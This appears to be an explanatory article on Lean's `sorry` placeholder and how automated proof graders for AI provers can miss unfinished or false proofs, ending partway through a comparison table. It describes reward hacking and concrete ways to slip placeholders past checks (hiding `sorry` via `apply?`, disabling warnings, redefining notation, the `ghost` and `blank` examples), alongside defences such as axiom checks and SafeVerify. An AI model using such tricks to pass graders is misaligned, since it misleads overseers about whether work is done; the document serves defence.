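# Sorry placeholders in Lean proofs: how language models satisfy formal checkers with unproven stubs

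## Lean proofs, the kernel and the word sorry

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. People write mathematical statements and proofs in it, and it checks the proofs step by step. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, and the current version is Lean 4. Mathematicians use it to produce formal proofs. Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a formal proof goes back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking all these steps by hand would take far too long, so a computer generally does it. Lean's users have also built a shared library, mathlib, which by Hales's count holds nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite.

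Lean also lets an author write `sorry` where a proof is missing. It prints a warning and continues with the rest of the file. This is convenient for a person halfway through a long proof. It becomes a problem when a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) writes the proof and another program accepts or rejects it without human review.

Human reading is no longer much of a safeguard for formal proofs. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long and took 11 days. Nobody will read all of that to look for a gap. People rely on Lean having accepted the proof, so they need to know what Lean does when it accepts one.

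### A statement and its proof

Here is a theorem small enough to take apart:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces two propositions, `p` and `q`, which can be any claims, and an assumption `h` that both hold (`∧` means "and"). The conclusion, that `q` and `p` both hold, comes after the last colon before `:=`. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which joins the `q` half of the assumption, `h.right`, and the `p` half, `h.left`, in that order.

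Programmers use types to sort data, so 5 is a whole number and "hello" is a piece of text. In Lean, a proposition is also a type, and the things of that type are its proofs. *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of the introductory textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains that stating a claim means writing down a proposition, and proving it means writing down a term (an expression) that has this proposition as its type. Lean can therefore check a proof by checking that an expression has the right type, which a computer can do without mathematical judgment.

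Anyone can therefore put a false or unproven claim in front of the `:=`. An early edition of the Lean community's *Mathematics in Lean* puts two well-formed theorem statements side by side. The first is 2 + 2 = 4, with the proof `rfl`, which works because both sides compute to the same number. The second is Fermat's Last Theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof.

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so an ugly proof is as good as an elegant one. A proof also can't show that the statement was the right one to prove. If whoever wrote `swap` had meant "or" but typed "and", Lean would check the "and" version and accept it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a page in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means.

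### From source text to accepted theorem

Few people write a long proof as a single expression. They use tactics, commands that transform or close the current goal. The same theorem with tactics looks like this:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The proof starts with one goal, `q ∧ p`. The tactic `constructor` splits it into two goals, `q` and `p`, and each `exact` line closes one of them with the matching half of `h`. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Other tactics do much more in a single line. `linarith`, for example, tries to prove an inequality by combining inequalities already available.

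Lean's elaborator runs these tactics and turns what the author wrote into a full proof object, which is a term in a much simpler core language. For `swap`, that term is essentially the one-line proof from before. The kernel then checks only the term, not the tactics, against the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel is small, and the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* mentions independent re-implementations of it in Rust and in Lean itself.

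This division of labour matters because the elaborator is large and anyone can extend it with new tactics and notation, so some of that code will have bugs. If a buggy tactic builds a bad proof term, the kernel rejects it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, the worst outcome is a confusing error message rather than an incorrect proof.

If `swap` passes the kernel's check, Lean adds it to the environment, its record of the definitions and theorems it has accepted so far. Lean processes a file one command at a time and updates the environment as it goes, so a later theorem can cite `swap` without proving it again. The environment holds the finished term but, according to the notes for Brown University's CS1715 course, not the tactics that produced it. At the end of the file, Lean saves the additions to disk so that other files can import them.

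When people who work with Lean say that a file compiles, they usually mean that Lean gets to the end of it without reporting an error. Strictly speaking, the compiler is the part of Lean that turns definitions into runnable programs. A file with warnings still compiles in the everyday sense. According to the Lean manual, however, a build gives assurance that the kernel has accepted a proof only if it succeeds "without error messages or warnings". The condition about warnings matters for `sorry` because Lean reports it with a warning rather than an error.

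### What people use sorry for

Suppose the author of `swap` has dealt with the first goal and wants to leave the second for tomorrow:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · sorry
```

This compiles, but Lean fills the gap with an axiom, `sorryAx`, and warns that the theorem uses `sorry`. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* says that `sorry` "magically produces a proof of anything". That includes `False`, which has no real proof, so `sorry` is worthless as a method of proof. An author who wants Lean to reject the gap can write an underscore instead. If Lean can't infer the missing term, it reports an error and shows the term's expected type.

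`sorry` is mostly useful for planning. The textbook recommends writing a long proof from the top down, with `sorry` in place of each subproof, and getting Lean to accept that version first. Any errors at this stage are errors in the outline. Once they are fixed, the author replaces each `sorry` with an actual proof. Without the placeholder, an author might spend a month proving five lemmas (intermediate results) and only then find that they are not enough to prove the theorem. The Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* page lists `sorry` among the tactics that are useful while writing a proof but should not appear in the final version. The same page lists `stop`, which discards the rest of a proof by applying `sorry` repeatedly.

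Using `sorry` this way also lets a group divide up a proof. De Moura, in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, compares the mathematician to a program manager who sets out the architecture while people around the world "fill the holes". The article's example is the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. The project had a blueprint that mapped every formal statement and its dependencies. Volunteers proved goals at weekends, and participants in a 2025 workshop finished the remaining ones in five eight-hour days. The project's leader, Alex Kontorovich, then added the last step. In a project like this, unproven lemmas can stay in the shared code as `sorry` for months, and everyone involved knows they are there.

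A `sorry` can also mark where someone else's answer should go. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 has exercises that list identities with `sorry` in place of each proof, and the reader has to replace them. Proof-checking software uses the same convention. AXLE's *verify proof* tool takes two inputs, the official statement with `sorry` in place of the proof and the submitted code, and compares them.

Language models get their problems in this form too. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover, a model trained to write Lean proofs, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of the prover's proofs later turned out to be faulty. An appendix gives a full example, a problem from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad. Given integers 1 < p < q < r such that (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1, show that (p, q, r) must be (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15). The first triple is easy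 to check, since 1 × 3 × 7 is 21 and 2 × 4 × 8 − 1 is 63, which is three times 21. The hard part is showing that no other triples work.

The prompt contains the theorem's statement in Lean followed by `sorry`, with instructions to complete the code and to write a detailed plan before the proof. The model writes several pages of ordinary mathematics. It calls the quotient k, argues that k can only be 1, 2 or 3, and checks each case. It finds no solutions for k = 1, (3, 5, 15) for k = 2 and (2, 4, 8) for k = 3.

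Next comes a sketch in Lean, and here `sorry` does another job. The sketch is a series of `have` steps, Lean's way of stating an intermediate claim inside a proof. The first one reads:

```lean
have h₂ : p ≥ 2 := by sorry
```

Two more steps are the claims that q is at least 3 and that r is at least 4. A fourth is the claim that (p, q, r) is one of the two triples. Each step has `sorry` in place of a proof, and so does the closing line.

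The fourth step restates the theorem's conclusion. The first three steps are trivial, so the whole difficulty of the problem is in the fourth, and the sketch contains none of the argument about k. In the finished proof that the model writes afterwards, the first step takes one line of `linarith` and the fourth takes pages. Lean can accept a sketch like this one, with a warning, but its acceptance indicates very little about how much of the proof is done.

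The sketch is still useful as a stage in a larger process, and DeepSeek built part of its training data from such sketches. Ren and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, write them, because such models struggle to produce complete Lean proofs. A smaller prover then tried to solve each `sorry` as a separate problem and could assume the steps before it. If it solved them all, combining the solutions gave a complete proof of the original theorem.

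Other proof assistants have the same device. Isabelle also has `sorry`, which its manual calls a "fake proof". Isabelle allows it only in interactive work or when the `quick_and_dirty` setting is on. Rocq, called Coq until recently, has `Admitted`, which gives up on the current proof and declares the goal an axiom, according to Coq's *Proof mode*. Agda has `postulate`, which it forbids in safe mode.

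### Specification gaming and the exact checker

Anyone who trains or scores an AI system needs a test of success, and the test is rarely the same as the task. Specification gaming means satisfying the test as written without doing the task. People call this reward hacking when the test supplies the reward in training. Neither term implies that the system intends to cheat. Training strengthens any behavior that scores well, including shortcuts.

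When a model is trained to answer questions, a second language model may grade its answers. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) note in *FormalRewardBench* that such judges tend to favour longer and more detailed explanations whether or not they are correct. The model in training can therefore raise its score by padding out wrong answers, because the score reflects the judge's preference rather than correctness.

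Human raters can be similarly fooled, since a confident wrong answer can persuade a tired reader. Incorrect code can pass unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code, because the tests only try particular inputs. For example, a sorting program tested on five lists can pass by storing the five sorted answers.

Formal proof seemed to solve this problem. A Lean theorem about all integers p, q and r can't be proved by memorising a short list of test cases. The kernel checks every step, and a persuasive comment next to a bad step doesn't affect the result. All valid proofs count equally, so there is no quality to rate. Ulusan and colleagues write that rewards from a proof assistant are "cheap, scalable, and perfectly accurate", whereas learned reward models (models trained to score answers) can suffer from reward hacking.

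In their own experiment, language models were far less reliable than Lean at judging Lean proofs. They built 250 pairs of one correct and one incorrect proof, mostly using Lean to confirm which was which, and asked language models to pick the correct one. Each pair was shown in both orders, and the best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly both times for 59.8% of pairs. Newer models would presumably do better.

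The argument for exactness is about the kernel, which checks whether a term proves a statement, given the axioms and theorems already in the environment. Rewards and benchmark scores come from the grader, the program around Lean that decides whether a submission counts as solved. The reward can fairly be called "perfectly accurate" only if the grader always gives Lean the right statement and interprets Lean's output correctly, including warnings.

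The Lean Language Reference, Lean's own manual, is more cautious on this point than the machine learning literature. It recommends different levels of checking for honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It puts "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs" in the malicious group.

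## What Lean records when a proof is left unfinished

A false statement is a good test of how Lean handles a placeholder, because no real proof could ever take the placeholder's place:

```lean
theorem one_eq_zero : 1 = 0 := by
  sorry
```

Lean checks this, prints one warning and adds `one_eq_zero` to the environment. Any later proof can then use the statement that 1 equals 0, even though the kernel has worked correctly.

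### From sorry to sorryAx

When the elaborator reaches `sorry`, the goal is `1 = 0`, so it needs a term of that type. It makes one from the axiom `sorryAx`. An axiom in Lean is a name with a type but no definition or proof, so whoever declares one is asking Lean to take it on trust. Leaving out a default value, the declaration of `sorryAx` is:

```lean
axiom sorryAx (α : Sort u) (synthetic : Bool) : α
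```

The first input, `α`, can be any proposition or any type of data. The second is a true-or-false flag that marks whether Lean inserted the placeholder itself after an error. The output has type `α`. If `α` is the proposition `1 = 0`, the output is a proof that 1 = 0. If `α` is `False`, the output is a proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows. If `α` is the type of natural numbers, the output is an unspecified natural number.

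The finished proof of `one_eq_zero` is essentially the term `sorryAx (1 = 0) false`. The kernel checks that this term has the type `1 = 0`, which it does by the declaration above. The kernel has no special rule for the axiom `sorryAx`. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book about the kernel, lists axioms among the ordinary kinds of declaration that the kernel handles, along with definitions and theorems.

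*Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's official manual, warns that Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. The chapter's example declares an axiom of type `False` and then proves 2 = 5 in one line. `sorryAx`, which comes with every copy of Lean, is at least as strong as that axiom.

### The warning and the build

For `one_eq_zero`, Lean prints `declaration uses 'sorry'`. Newer versions put backticks around `sorry` instead of quotation marks, which could break a program that searches for the exact text.

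By default, `lake build`, the usual command for building a Lean project, fails only on errors, so a project containing `one_eq_zero` builds successfully. The option `--wfail` makes the build fail on warnings too. Without it, a program that checks only whether the build succeeded will count 1 = 0 as proved.

Since August 2025, users have also been able to turn the warning off. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.22.0* (2025), describe a new option called `warn.sorry`, which is on by default. Dillies (2026), in *Per-folder leanOptions*, had an innocent reason for wanting to turn it off in part of formal-conjectures, a collection of conjectures stated in Lean. Those files are full of `sorry` because nobody has proofs to put there, so warnings about them aren't useful.

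The option affects only the message, and `sorryAx` stays in the proof term. A missing warning is therefore weak evidence that a proof is complete, which is a problem for graders that rely on the warning.

### Listing the axioms

The more direct approach is to ask Lean which axioms a theorem rests on:

```lean
#print axioms one_eq_zero
-- 'one_eq_zero' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The second line is Lean's answer, written here as a comment. An axiom in this list is not automatically a bad sign, since most serious mathematics in Lean uses some or all of three standard ones:

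- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that has at least one. Classical reasoning in Lean rests on it, including the rule that every proposition is either true or false.
- `Quot.sound` makes two things equal in a quotient, a type built by treating related things as the same. Fractions are the familiar case, where 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number.

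The Lean Language Reference calls these three benign and tells readers to check that a theorem's list contains nothing else. Lean ships with four other axioms. One is `sorryAx`, and the other three record that a proof relied on Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel. Any other axiom on the list may be one that somebody declared or one that a tactic generated, and the theorem is only as trustworthy as that axiom. For example, the tactic `native_decide`, which has Lean's compiler do a calculation, creates a new axiom each time someone uses it.

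### How a theorem inherits the gap

The list matters most for theorems that look finished. This one cites the false theorem from before:

```lean
theorem trouble : False :=
  absurd one_eq_zero (by decide)
```

Here `by decide` proves that 1 and 0 are different, and `absurd` derives any statement from a claim and its refutation. Neither the text nor the proof term contains `sorry`, as the term only mentions `one_eq_zero` by name. Lean prints no warning for `trouble`. The editor marks it with the blue double check marks of an accepted proof because, according to The Lean Language Reference, those marks ignore gaps in the theorems it cites. But `#print axioms trouble` gives `[sorryAx]` again, since the command follows every citation down to the axioms.

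Newcomers are surprised that Lean lets a proof use a lemma whose own proof is `sorry`. In *does lean use the proof of a lemma when applying it?*, rzeta0 (2024) had cited such a lemma and expected an error. Kyle Miller, one of Lean's developers, answered that Lean looks only at a lemma's statement when applying it. As far as the logic is concerned, `sorry` is a use of an axiom, and people treat it as an unfinished proof "by convention". In the same discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard called `sorry` "viral" because `#print axioms` reports it for any theorem that depends on it, even through other lemmas.

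Lean does not recheck a lemma's proof each time the lemma is cited. This is a sensible design, since rechecking would make a library the size of mathlib unusable, but it means that nobody can tell whether a theorem is fully proved by reading only its own few lines.

A theorem can also cite an unfinished lemma that isn't visible in the file. Wieser (2025), in *sorry warning not shown when Elab.async is disabled*, posted two theorems that both "prove" `False`. Each uses a tactic that moves part of the proof into a separate helper lemma, whose proof is `sorry`. With `Elab.async`, a parallel-processing option, turned off, Lean warned about the first theorem but not the second. Wieser attributed this to Lean reusing the first helper lemma. Miller added that Lean stores these helpers by what they state, regardless of how they are proved. The second theorem therefore got no warning despite having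 `sorry` in its text, because by the time Lean checked it, the `sorry` was in a lemma it cited.

### Placeholders that Lean inserts itself

Lean also creates placeholders that nobody asked for. Here is the `swap` theorem again, with a mistake in the third line:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.left
  · exact h.left
```

The first goal is `q`, but `h.left` is a proof of `p`, so Lean reports an error there. It then fills the broken spot with a placeholder and goes on to the second goal, which has no error. This lets an author see several mistakes at once instead of finding them one at a time. Lean can then add `swap` to the environment, so that later theorems that cite it don't all fail as well.

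A placeholder of this kind is synthetic, while one that comes from an author typing `sorry` is natural. A true-or-false flag in `sorryAx` marks the difference in the proof term, and the kernel accepts either setting. The flag also affects which messages Lean shows, so that one mistake produces one message where it might otherwise have produced a dozen. Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry*, a page of documentation for people who write extensions, explains that synthetic placeholders tend to suppress further errors. It gives the `sorry` warning as an example of a message that Lean leaves out, on the assumption that the author has already seen an error.

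The assumption holds only if there was an error. The page therefore includes a rule that any code that creates a synthetic placeholder must also log an error. The kernel does not enforce this rule, so it is up to whoever programs each of Lean's many tactics to follow it.

Kurkiewicz (2024), in *not a soundness issue*, found that a test release of Lean 4.9 accepted a false lemma. The lemma claimed that 2n is divisible by 3 for every n, which is false for n = 1. The main part of its "proof" argued for an unrelated claim, that (m + 3)ⁿ⁺¹ and mⁿ⁺¹ leave the same remainder on division by 3. Lean should have given an error because the argument didn't match the goal, but it accepted the lemma, and Kurkiewicz used it to prove `False` in a second lemma.

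Kurkiewicz at first reported this as a soundness bug, a fault in the kernel that lets false statements through. Miller ran `#print axioms` on the first lemma and got `[sorryAx]`. One of the tactics had apparently created a placeholder without reporting it. The next test release rejected the same code with the missing error. The kernel had been right in the narrow sense that the lemma does follow from `sorryAx`, but a user who relied on Lean's messages could not have known that the proof depended on it.

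Lean's behaviour doesn't always match its documentation in the other direction either. *Why does this declaration use `sorry`?* (Hanson, 2026) describes a theorem whose whole proof was `rfl`. The editor showed no error, and the only visible sign of a problem was Lean's `sorry` warning. The proof term turned out to be a placeholder. One person who replied found a likely reason for the failure, but not for the missing error.

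### Tactics that close a goal with a placeholder

Some tactics produce placeholders as part of their normal operation. The important one here is `apply?`. It searches the library for theorems that might help with the current goal and prints suggestions, each starting with "Try this". If no suggestion finishes the goal, `apply?` closes it with a placeholder. So this is another way to "prove" the false theorem:

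```lean
theorem one_eq_zero : 1 = 0 := by
  apply?
```

A search for the word `sorry` doesn't find a proof left unfinished with `apply?`. The author is supposed to replace `apply?` with one of its suggestions, just as they would eventually replace a `sorry`.

Other tactics insert placeholders when recovering from errors. Lean's documentation gives the example of `cases`, which splits a proof into cases and can fill the unsolved ones with placeholders. The tactic `all_goals` runs another tactic on every open goal. In recovery mode, it puts a placeholder wherever that tactic fails, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.20.0* (2025). Some debugging options replace entire proofs. One, added in Lean 4.16, ignores every theorem's proof and uses `sorry` instead.

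For a long time `apply?` also broke the rule about synthetic placeholders. *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (Zhu, 2025) traced the problem to `admitGoal`, which makes its placeholders synthetic by default. `apply?` called it without logging an error. The `sorry` warning usually still appeared, but in Lean 4.9 a second error in the same proof could suppress every error and warning, and some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's faulty proofs passed the check because of this. Zhu found a variant that still worked in the then-current version, and within days the developers had a fix ready for a release candidate of Lean 4.20.

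In May 2025, Lean users going through the proofs from Ren and colleagues argued on Zulip, the community's chat site, about whether `apply?` should close the goal at all. Zhu thought the tactic should leave the goal open when it finds nothing. The mathematician Patrick Massot objected to making Lean less pleasant for people for the sake of AI agents, and suggested an optional setting for the agents. Zhu replied that the change would be good for people too.

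Eric Wieser asked why it was a problem for tactics to use `sorry`, and made the case for the existing behaviour. He argued that someone who types `apply?` is still working on that goal and knows it is unsolved, so an error would only annoy them, as would a warning that `apply?` does nothing.

Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, answered that the behaviour makes proofs frustrating to debug. Lean reports that a declaration uses `sorry`, but the author can't find the word anywhere, and a beginner may never suspect `apply?`. This objection was already a little out of date, because Lean 4.16, released three months earlier, labels most placeholders with their source position and lets authors click through to it, though this only helps people who know to look for it.

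Leni Aniva, who develops software that connects AI systems to Lean, wanted tactics to signal failure by throwing an exception. A program can silently ignore a line in a message log, but not an exception.

Wieser is right about what is convenient for people typing proofs, and Aniva is right about programs. But the issue matters less for grading than the argument suggests, because a grader would need to look for `sorryAx` even if `apply?` had been changed. The change would have removed one way to get a placeholder without typing `sorry`, but error recovery would still produce others, as would any tactic with a bug like Kurkiewicz's.

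### Unfinished definitions

So far the placeholder has stood in for a proof. It can also stand in for a piece of data, as when a project needs to mention a number before anyone has defined it:

```lean
def daysInWeek : Nat := sorry
def moonsOfJupiter : Nat := sorry

theorem same : daysInWeek = moonsOfJupiter := rfl
```

Before Lean 4.16, this worked. Lean turned both definitions into the same term, `sorryAx Nat false`, and `rfl` proves that any term equals itself. Lean would warn about the two definitions, but the theorem's proof contained no `sorry`, and it would stop working once somebody replaced the placeholders with the actual numbers.

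The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.16.0* (2025) describes a change that makes each `sorry` an author writes distinct from every other. For a placeholder that stands for a number, Lean now uses `sorryAx` to produce a function from tags to numbers, rather than a number directly, and applies that function to a tag unique to the placeholder. If `daysInWeek` and `moonsOfJupiter` are both defined with `sorry`, they become the values of an unknown function at two different inputs. Nothing implies that those values are equal, so `rfl` fails to prove that they are.

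Placeholders that Lean inserts after elaboration errors are an exception. The developers left them interchangeable because making them unique tended to cause a series of confusing further errors.

The change also doesn't help with a function whose input comes before the colon:

```lean
def score (n : Nat) : Nat := sorry

theorem flat : score 3 = score 8 := rfl
```

The proof of `flat` still goes through because `score` contains only one `sorry`, and its tag doesn't depend on `n`, so `score` returns the same unknown number for every input. With `def score : Nat → Nat := sorry`, the placeholder instead stands for an unknown function, which may give different values at 3 and 8, so the proof fails. The two definitions become interchangeable once a real body replaces the `sorry`.

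Marti (2026), in *Weird behavior of sorried definitions*, discovered this while working with an AI system, which "managed to prove all sorts of things" about a function that had no definition yet. In the simplified example, one theorem states that the function's value at 0 is 5, with `sorry` as the proof. The values at 1 and 2 then follow immediately, without either proof needing its own `sorry`. Marti had expected that nobody could prove anything about these other values. The AI was looking for proofs that Lean would accept, and there is no sign that it was trying to trick anyone.

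An axiom check still catches all of these theorems because each one depends on a definition that contains `sorryAx`. Unique placeholders mostly help people working on an unfinished project avoid building on a theorem that is true only because of how Lean fills gaps. Miller, who designed the feature, said it was meant to prevent "accidental non-theorems".

Lean tags a `sorry` with its position in the file, which has had at least one odd side effect. Ang (2025) posted a puzzle in which the entire goal is `sorry`, yet a lemma about rational numbers rewrites something inside it. Miller's explanation was that tactics have access to too much of the encoding. The lemma presumably rewrote a number in the tag.

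## How automated graders look for placeholders

A grader can catch an unfinished proof by checking the text of the file, the messages that Lean prints, or the environment that Lean builds. Checking the text takes the least work and is the easiest to evade.

Three kinds of unfinished proof have come up so far: `one_eq_zero` with a typed `sorry`, `one_eq_zero` with `apply?`, and `trouble`, which cites an unfinished theorem. Graders also have to handle a fourth kind, where the theorem is in the file but Lean never adds it to the environment.

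### Searching the text

The simplest grader searches the file for the word `sorry`. This takes almost no time and catches the first version of `one_eq_zero`. It misses the version with `apply?`, and it misses `trouble` if the unfinished theorem is in another file. Lean also lets users define their own notation, so a submission could give `sorry` a different name in a line or two. The search also raises false alarms when the word appears only in a comment.

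A grader could ban more words. One of the Lean users reviewing the proofs from Ren and colleagues searched for `apply?` in DeepSeek's solutions to miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems stated in Lean, and found it in a single file. The search worked because the users already knew which tactic to look for. Auguste Poiroux, who develops a tool for running Lean from other programs, asked which other tactics belonged on the list. It's hard to see how such a list could be complete, since anyone can write a new tactic that uses `sorry`.

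### Reading Lean's messages

The exit code is the number a program returns to report success or failure. The exit code alone is nearly useless for detecting placeholders, because `lake build` returns success for all three examples. The grader must also read the warnings or turn them into failures with `--wfail`.

Warnings catch a typed `sorry` and usually one inserted by a tactic. When a theorem relies on an unfinished lemma, the warning appears only at the lemma. If that lemma is in the submitted file, the grader can reject the whole file, but this also rejects some finished theorems that don't depend on the lemma. If the lemma is in an imported file, the messages about the submission don't reveal the gap. A submission can also switch the warning off with `warn.sorry`, and Lean sometimes fails to print it, as with the second of the two "proofs" of `False` that Wieser posted.

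The messages can also disappear altogether, as in the Lean 4.9 fault that Zhu traced to `apply?`. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, shortened Zhu's example to this:

```lean
theorem ghost : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Lean sorts types into levels called universes. The second line introduces a level that the theorem's statement doesn't mention, which is an error. Lean doesn't show the error message because the message contains the synthetic placeholder that `apply?` used to close the goal, and Lean assumes that such messages repeat an earlier one. The error still stops Lean from finishing the theorem, so Lean never adds `ghost` to the environment or prints the `sorry` warning.

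The resulting file contains a supposed proof of `False` but produces no errors or warnings. The editor showed no problems in Zhu's original version, and `lake build --wfail` succeeded. A grader that relies on messages, as DeepSeek's did, cannot distinguish this file from a correct proof.

Morrison called it a user interface bug rather than a soundness bug, because no later proof could cite `ghost`. Lean 4.13 and later print the messages for this example. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean 4.20 also changed `apply?` so that its placeholder is no longer synthetic.

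### Flags from a proof server

Many AI projects send their proofs to a server that runs Lean and returns a structured answer. One of these is the Kimina Lean Server. Marco Dos Santos ran it on an unfinished proof that Ren and colleagues had printed in their paper, and got three flags:

- `has_error` was false.
- `is_valid_no_sorry` was false.
- `is_valid_with_sorry` was true.

The server had detected the placeholder, but this would help only a grader that used the second flag. A grader that accepted anything without an error would have counted the proof as solved. The third flag is legitimately used to check proof sketches with deliberate gaps.

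In 2026 Axiom, the company behind AXLE, changed its *check* tool to report `sorry` as a warning instead of an error. Any program that checked only for errors would need updating to catch `sorry`.

A server that works out its flags from Lean's messages also inherits the faults of whichever Lean version it runs. Leni Aniva's Pantograph avoids some of these faults by working one tactic at a time and rejecting any tactic that produces a placeholder. But a model then has to submit its proof step by step, and anyone with only a finished file would first need to break it into steps.

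### Checking the axioms

In an axiom check, the grader runs `#print axioms` on the theorem and rejects it if the list contains anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This check doesn't depend on warnings, and it catches a typed `sorry`, a placeholder from a tactic and a gap inherited from a lemma, because all of them depend on `sorryAx`.

For a theorem like `ghost`, `#print axioms` gives an "unknown constant" error, so a grader that only searches the output for `sorryAx` will accept the theorem. Jason Rute proposed a stricter rule, under which a theorem passes only if Lean prints a list of its axioms and the list contains only the standard ones.

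Strict checkers also reject some legitimate proofs. SafeVerify, a checker that allows only the standard axioms, rejected a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 that used `native_decide`, because the proof also relies on Lean's compiler. Whoever sets up the grader decides whether to allow such proofs.

The axiom check has also had bugs of its own. In 2025, Zhu came across this one in Lean 4.19 while looking into DeepSeek's proofs:

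```lean
universe u

theorem blank : False := by
  let a {α : Type u} : α → α := id
  sorry

#print axioms blank
-- 'blank' does not depend on any axioms
```

The command's answer is seriously wrong. The proof of `False` explicitly uses `sorry`, and Lean 4.18 correctly listed `sorryAx` for the same code.

The trigger is again a universe level that appears in the proof but not in the statement. Zhu attributed the fault to the way Lean processes theorems in parallel. After the error, `blank` was in the elaborator's record of known theorems but missing from the kernel's. The command found the name in the elaborator's record, so it reported no error. The code that collects axioms then searched the kernel's record, didn't find `blank`, and returned an empty list without examining any proof.

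A check for errors still caught `blank`, because Lean reported an error for the mismatch that kept it out of the kernel's record, along with the usual `sorry` warning. A build would therefore fail. No other proof could use the theorem either, since the kernel reported an "unknown constant" and rejected any proof that cited it.

In a similar case that September, Wieser (2025) posted a theorem about lists in *Kernel error in list index notation*. `#print axioms` showed no `sorry` for the theorem, although the kernel had reported an error in its proof. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who think they have proved something in Lean, requires both a build without errors and a clean list of axioms. Both 2025 cases fail the first requirement.

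A second tool may not add an independent check if it shares code with the first. In *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, Wieser (2025) asked whether Lean's proof rechecker could forbid extra axioms, and SafeVerify's developer replied that SafeVerify already did. Zhu pointed out that SafeVerify used the same axiom-collecting code that had failed on `blank`. Rob Lewis's Lean autograder uses that code too. Lean's developers later fixed another gap in the code, which, according to The Lean Language Reference, had missed axioms that other axioms refer to.

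### Finding the theorem and comparing its statement

The simplest defence against `ghost` is to check that the theorem exists. After running the submission, the grader looks up the theorem's name in the environment and rejects the proof if the name is missing. Morrison thought that any AI pipeline or student autograder should be responsible for this check. A file could redefine the word `theorem` to do nothing, and Lean would then accept any "theorem" without adding it to the environment.

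A grader can't learn anything about a proof by looking up the theorem's name, because Lean adds a theorem proved by `sorry` to the environment like any other. The grader also has to check the right record, since in Lean 4.19 `blank` was in one record but not the other.

The name also doesn't guarantee that the model proved the right statement. One Lean user showed how to "prove" that √2 = 2 by redefining the notation `Real.sqrt` to return its input unchanged. The theorem looks the same, but Lean interprets it as 2 = 2.

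To catch this, a grader needs a reference copy of the statement from a trusted source. SafeVerify takes two compiled files, one with the official statement and `sorry` for its proof, and one with the submission. When its author, who goes by GasStationManager, ran it on the √2 example, SafeVerify rejected the theorem because its type did not match the required one.

The Lean autograder works on the same principle. Lewis wrote it to grade students' homework and was surprised that people used it on AI systems. Morrison tried it on `ghost` with two versions of Lean and got a correct result each time. Lean 4.15 adds the theorem to the environment, so the autograder reported "Proof contains sorry". Lean 4.9 doesn't add it, so the autograder reported "Declaration not found in submission".

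Comparing the submitted statement with the official copy wouldn't by itself catch a `sorry`, because the official copy has one too. The autograder, SafeVerify and AXLE's *verify proof* catch placeholders because they also check the axioms. AXLE has separate failure messages for a changed statement, a forbidden axiom and a proof that uses `sorry`.

According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, SafeVerify also rejects definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe`, partly because an infinite loop could otherwise satisfy the specification of a coding task. It does not check for keywords such as `implemented_by`, which replaces the code that runs for a definition, because these are hard to detect in compiled files.

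### Replaying the proof through a kernel

lean4checker takes the definitions and proofs that Lean has saved to disk and runs them through the kernel again. This protects against tactics that use Lean's internals to add a theorem without the kernel checking it, and against bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted.

lean4checker replays proofs through the kernel, but this doesn't catch placeholders. `sorryAx` is an axiom, so a proof that uses it passes the second time for the same reason it passed the first. If a theorem never reached the environment, lean4checker has nothing to replay. It reported no problem on Zhu's example in Lean 4.9.

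The Equational Theories project worked out which algebraic laws imply which others, with Lean proofs that 10,657 implications were true and 586,925 were false. In *Checks for correctness*, Rute (2025) asked the project whether anyone had checked these proofs for extra axioms and whether all of them had reached lean4checker. Rute had no particular reason to suspect a problem, but with nearly 600,000 theorems, nobody would notice by eye if some were missing.

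A grader can also use an independently written kernel, such as lean4lean or nanoda. The Lean Language Reference lists fixes for some kernel bugs in its release notes, and a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in all the others. But a separate kernel is no better at catching `sorry` unless the grader also restricts the axioms.

The tool comparator checks a submission against a "challenge" file, in which someone trusted has written the official statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. It builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents malicious code from doing damage outside it. It then exports the proof in a plain format and checks it outside the sandbox. The submission passes only if its statements, including every definition they use, match the challenge exactly, the chosen kernels accept the proofs, and the proofs use only permitted axioms.

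### What each check catches

| Check | Typed `sorry` | Placeholder from a tactic | Gap inherited from a lemma | Theorem not in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search for `sorry` | Caught | Missed | Caught only if the search covers the lemma | Missed |
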